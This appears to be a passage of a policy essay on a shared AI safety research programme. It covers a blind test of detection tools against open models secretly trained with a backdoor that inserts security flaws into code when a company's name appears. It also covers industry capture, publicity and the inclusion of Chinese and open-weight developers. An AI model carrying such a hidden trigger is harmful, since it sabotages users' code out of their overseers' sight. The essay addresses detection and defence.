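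A blind test would be more convincing. An independent group could take 20 copies of an open model and secretly train ten of them to misbehave, for example by adding a security flaw to code whenever a certain company's name appears. Teams using the programme's tools would then have to identify those ten. A team that selected ten copies at random would get five right on average, and at least nine right only about once in 1,800 attempts. The organisers should announce beforehand what score would count as success and publish every team's result.

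If the tools could not find a flaw that researchers had planted in a small open model, developers should not rely on them for a frontier model. Passing this test would not prove that the tools could detect a model that had learned to deceive by itself, because planted behaviour may be easier to find.

### Capture, publicity and missing developers

The largest firms could dominate such a programme without winning any votes, because they would supply most of the money, the best models and many of the jobs that researchers hope to get later. Limiting the share of the fund that each company provides would help. OpenAI provides about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, which seems tolerable while a public body runs the selection. The limit would not stop a developer from giving better access to researchers it likes, so the committee should publish which groups asked for access and which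 received it. Some influence would remain, which is a good reason to keep separate public funding for researchers who want nothing to do with the companies.

The companies might also use the programme mainly for publicity. 李 reports that someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted whether SAFA, the planned standards body, would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create an institution to answer public concern. The funding so far gives this criticism some support, since the Alignment Project's £27 million is roughly 4 per cent of what PROMETHEUS cost, before adjusting for inflation. But publicity can be useful if it commits a company to something that others can check. Members should report each year how much they paid, how many engineers they lent and which findings changed their models, so that others can see if a company joined for the publicity and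 contributed little.

Chinese developers are harder to include. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the conference behind the Singapore Consensus. Contributors to the document included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and scientists from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Song and colleagues identified "areas of mutual interest", such as risk thresholds and some evaluations, in which even competitors gain by sharing. But the contributors took part as individuals, so the Singapore Consensus does not bind their employers.

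Bucknall and colleagues examine the risks of rival countries doing research together. The work might make everyone's AI more capable, help one side catch up, reveal secrets, or let one side plant a hidden weakness in shared software. They find that shared protocols and methods for verifying facts about another party's AI may be especially suitable areas for joint work. In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union developed ways to verify nuclear tests together despite far deeper hostility. An AI programme could therefore have an open level, where any developer, from any country, helps to write the incident format and test protocols, and a closed level for confidential reports of flaws. Chinese companies might refuse to join, or governments might forbid it, but the companies could still use the work published at the open level.

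Open-weight developers let anyone download and alter their models. 李 reports that SAFA is not expected to assess many of them at first, and that some people fear these developers will have little say in its standards. A shared research programme has more reason to invite them, because university researchers need models whose inner workings they can study. The developer of an open-weight model often cannot see what users do with it, so the programme would have to collect incident reports from users and from companies that host the model. The developer also cannot recall a dangerous model, which is why the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists safeguards for "irreversible release" as a separate gap in regulation. Basic research could usefully test whether a safeguard can survive deliberate attempts to train it away.
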